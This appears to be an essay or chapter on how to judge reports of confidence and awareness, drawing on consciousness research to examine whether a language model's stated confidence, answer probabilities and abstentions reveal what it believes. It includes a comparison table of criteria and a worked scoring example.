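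### Whether a report deserves special trust

Many people would say a person is the best judge of her own confidence. In *Better tests of consciousness are needed*, Ogilvie and Carruthers (2014) defend a modest version of this view, that reports are sometimes the best evidence of what people experience.

*Measuring Perceptual Consciousness* (Persuh, 2018) argues that reports have no special status. Suppose John says "I see a red circle". He learned the word "red" by hearing people use it for things such as strawberries and blood, and he now uses it when he has a similar experience. Persuh concludes that John is sorting stimuli into categories, much as he does when pressing a key in a forced-choice task. Even a report of "no experience" depends on the available options, as it did for the blindsight patients GR and SL.

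This is a good reason to check reports for bias, but it doesn't show that other measures are just as good. Two ways of sorting stimuli can still differ in how much they depend on what a person experiences.

Nisbett and Wilson proposed testing whether people explain their own behaviour better than outside observers do. If they don't, we needn't assume they have privileged knowledge of it. Newell and Shanks reply that later studies found people did have an advantage over observers.

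The case for trusting a model's reports is weaker. John learned "red" while looking at red things, but a model first learned phrases such as "I'm 95% sure" from text in which other people described their confidence, and most of that text had nothing to do with the model's own accuracy. Later training may also have rewarded it for sounding sure. Its ratings can still be informative, but researchers have to show this. Nisbett and Wilson's test carries over well because a second model can serve as the observer. This version also tests for privileged access, as described earlier.

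### When measures agree

Researchers also tend to trust a result more if several measures support it. Suppose two signals each indicate whether an answer is right, each is correct 80% of the time, and half of all answers are right. When the signals agree, they are correct 94% of the time if their errors are independent, but only 80% of the time if one copies the other.

The Iowa gambling task shows why it also matters what each measure reflects. Bechara and colleagues had found that people sweated slightly more before choosing from a bad deck, and took this as an unconscious warning. In the several studies Newell and Shanks compare, awareness appeared by about card 20 and better choices by about card 40, but sweating began to differ between the decks at about card 80 in one study and about card 30 in another. When researchers changed the game so that the good decks had the large wins and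 losses, people sweated more before choosing those. The sweating may therefore reflect uncertainty about the outcome rather than a warning against a bad choice.

Comparisons between rating scales have a similar problem. Jimenez and colleagues describe an experiment in which visibility reports seemed the most exhaustive measure when people gave them after identifying a stimulus, but confidence ratings did better when the rating came first. Researchers can't say which scale is better without a theory of why the order matters.

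The philosopher Matthias Michel argues that researchers have to refine measures and theories of consciousness together, because they need measures to test a theory and some theory to decide which measure to trust. Early thermometers raised the same difficulty, because nobody had a correct temperature to check them against. Scientists compared instruments, worked out why they disagreed, and used what they learned to build better ones.

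This approach suits language models and is in one respect easier to use with them. Researchers have an answer key for correctness, and in open models they can alter one signal and see whether another changes. That helps them tell whether two signals agree independently or one copies the other. But a theory that fits one model may not fit its successor, so researchers have to repeat the work when developers change the training.

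| Criterion | Use with people | Application to models | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustiveness | Needed before a zero reading can show unawareness | Compare the signal with what probes find | Can expose gaps but not prove completeness |
| Exclusiveness | Keeps unconscious knowledge out of a measure of awareness | Check whether the signal predicts things unrelated to correctness | Carries over; stated confidence often fails |
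| Reliability | Guards against social pressure, loss aversion and chance variation | Reword the question instead of repeating it | Carries over in a changed form |
| Relevance | Ensures the question concerns the information people used | Match the question to the outcome; alter internal activity | Carries over and is easier to test |
| Immediacy | Limits forgetting, but asking early can change awareness | Ask in a separate copy of the conversation | Mostly solved |
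| Sensitivity | Prevents a vague question from hiding knowledge | Try several scales and paired comparisons | Carries over |
| Guessing and zero correlation | Detect knowledge that people don't know they have | Hold one signal constant and test the other | Needs modification |
| Incentives for truth | Reward people for accurate reports | Reward accurate ratings in training | Prompts are not enough, and training changes the model |
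| Use in behaviour | Reveals knowledge without a verbal report | Measure abstention and steer internal activity | Carries over, but favours signals that predict action |
| First-person authority | Gives reports special weight, though researchers dispute this | Compare the model's ratings with another model's | Researchers have to demonstrate it |
| Agreement among measures | Makes a bias in one measure a less likely explanation | Check that the signals don't share a source | Useful only if errors are partly independent |

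### One answer, three purposes

The model in our earlier example chose option B with a probability of 0.62, reported 95% confidence, and then withdrew its answer. Suppose it would have gained one point for a right answer and lost two for a wrong one. How much weight each of these three signals deserves depends on what we want to know.

**Predicting correctness.** The relevant evidence is the model's record on similar questions. If it answers directly, without reasoning first, and its answers with a probability near 0.62 have been right 62% of the time, then 62% is the best starting estimate. A stated confidence of 95% shouldn't change that estimate much if the model's stated confidence adds as little information about correctness as it did in Kumaran's data.

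The withdrawal should lower the estimate a little. Suppose the model withholds 50% of its wrong answers and 40% of its right ones, a difference within the range Kumaran found. The odds that B is right are 0.62/0.38, or 1.63. Multiplying them by 40/50 gives 1.31, or a probability of 57%. This adjustment is probably too large, because the model withholds answers more often when its answer probability is low, and we have already taken that probability into account.

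For a model that reasons before answering, stated confidence may be the better starting point. To check this, a researcher would have to compare the two signals on that model's past answers.

**Predicting action.** The best evidence that the model will withhold B again under the same rules is that it has just done so. At zero temperature, an identical prompt should produce the same decision. If the rules or the wording change, we need the other signals as well.

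The 95% rating helps predict whether the model will withhold its answer, but only when compared with the model's other ratings. Suppose the model withholds 10% of the answers it rates at 99% and 45% of those it rates at 95%. A 95% rating is then a sign that it may withhold the answer, although a user who took the number at face value would expect the model to stand by it. The answer probability can improve the prediction further.

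**Attributing a belief.** If "belief" means a fairly stable state that guides many kinds of behaviour, no single measurement is enough to establish how strongly the model believes that B is right. Under these rules, answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is above 67%, so the model's withdrawal fits a belief of 62% and conflicts with one of 95%. But the model might have withdrawn because the prompt made it cautious about everything.

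Researchers could separate these explanations by varying the penalty across copies of the conversation. If a wrong answer loses 1.5 points, answering is worthwhile when the chance of being right is above 60%, and with a penalty of 0.25 points that threshold falls to 20%. A model that answers when the penalty is 1.5 points but withdraws when it is 2 behaves as if B had a 60% to 67% chance of being right. A model that still withdraws at 0.25 is showing general caution or isn't following the rules.

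They could then reword the question, let the model look up the answer for a small penalty, or have it advise someone else whether to rely on B. If its decisions kept implying a confidence of about 62%, they would have good reason to attribute that degree of belief to it and to treat "95%" as a habit of speech. If the figure changed with every wording or kind of decision, the model would have no single degree of belief in B for any of the signals to measure. The results of Smolin and Wilder suggest that such a test is more likely to find a stable belief in the strongest models than in weaker ones.
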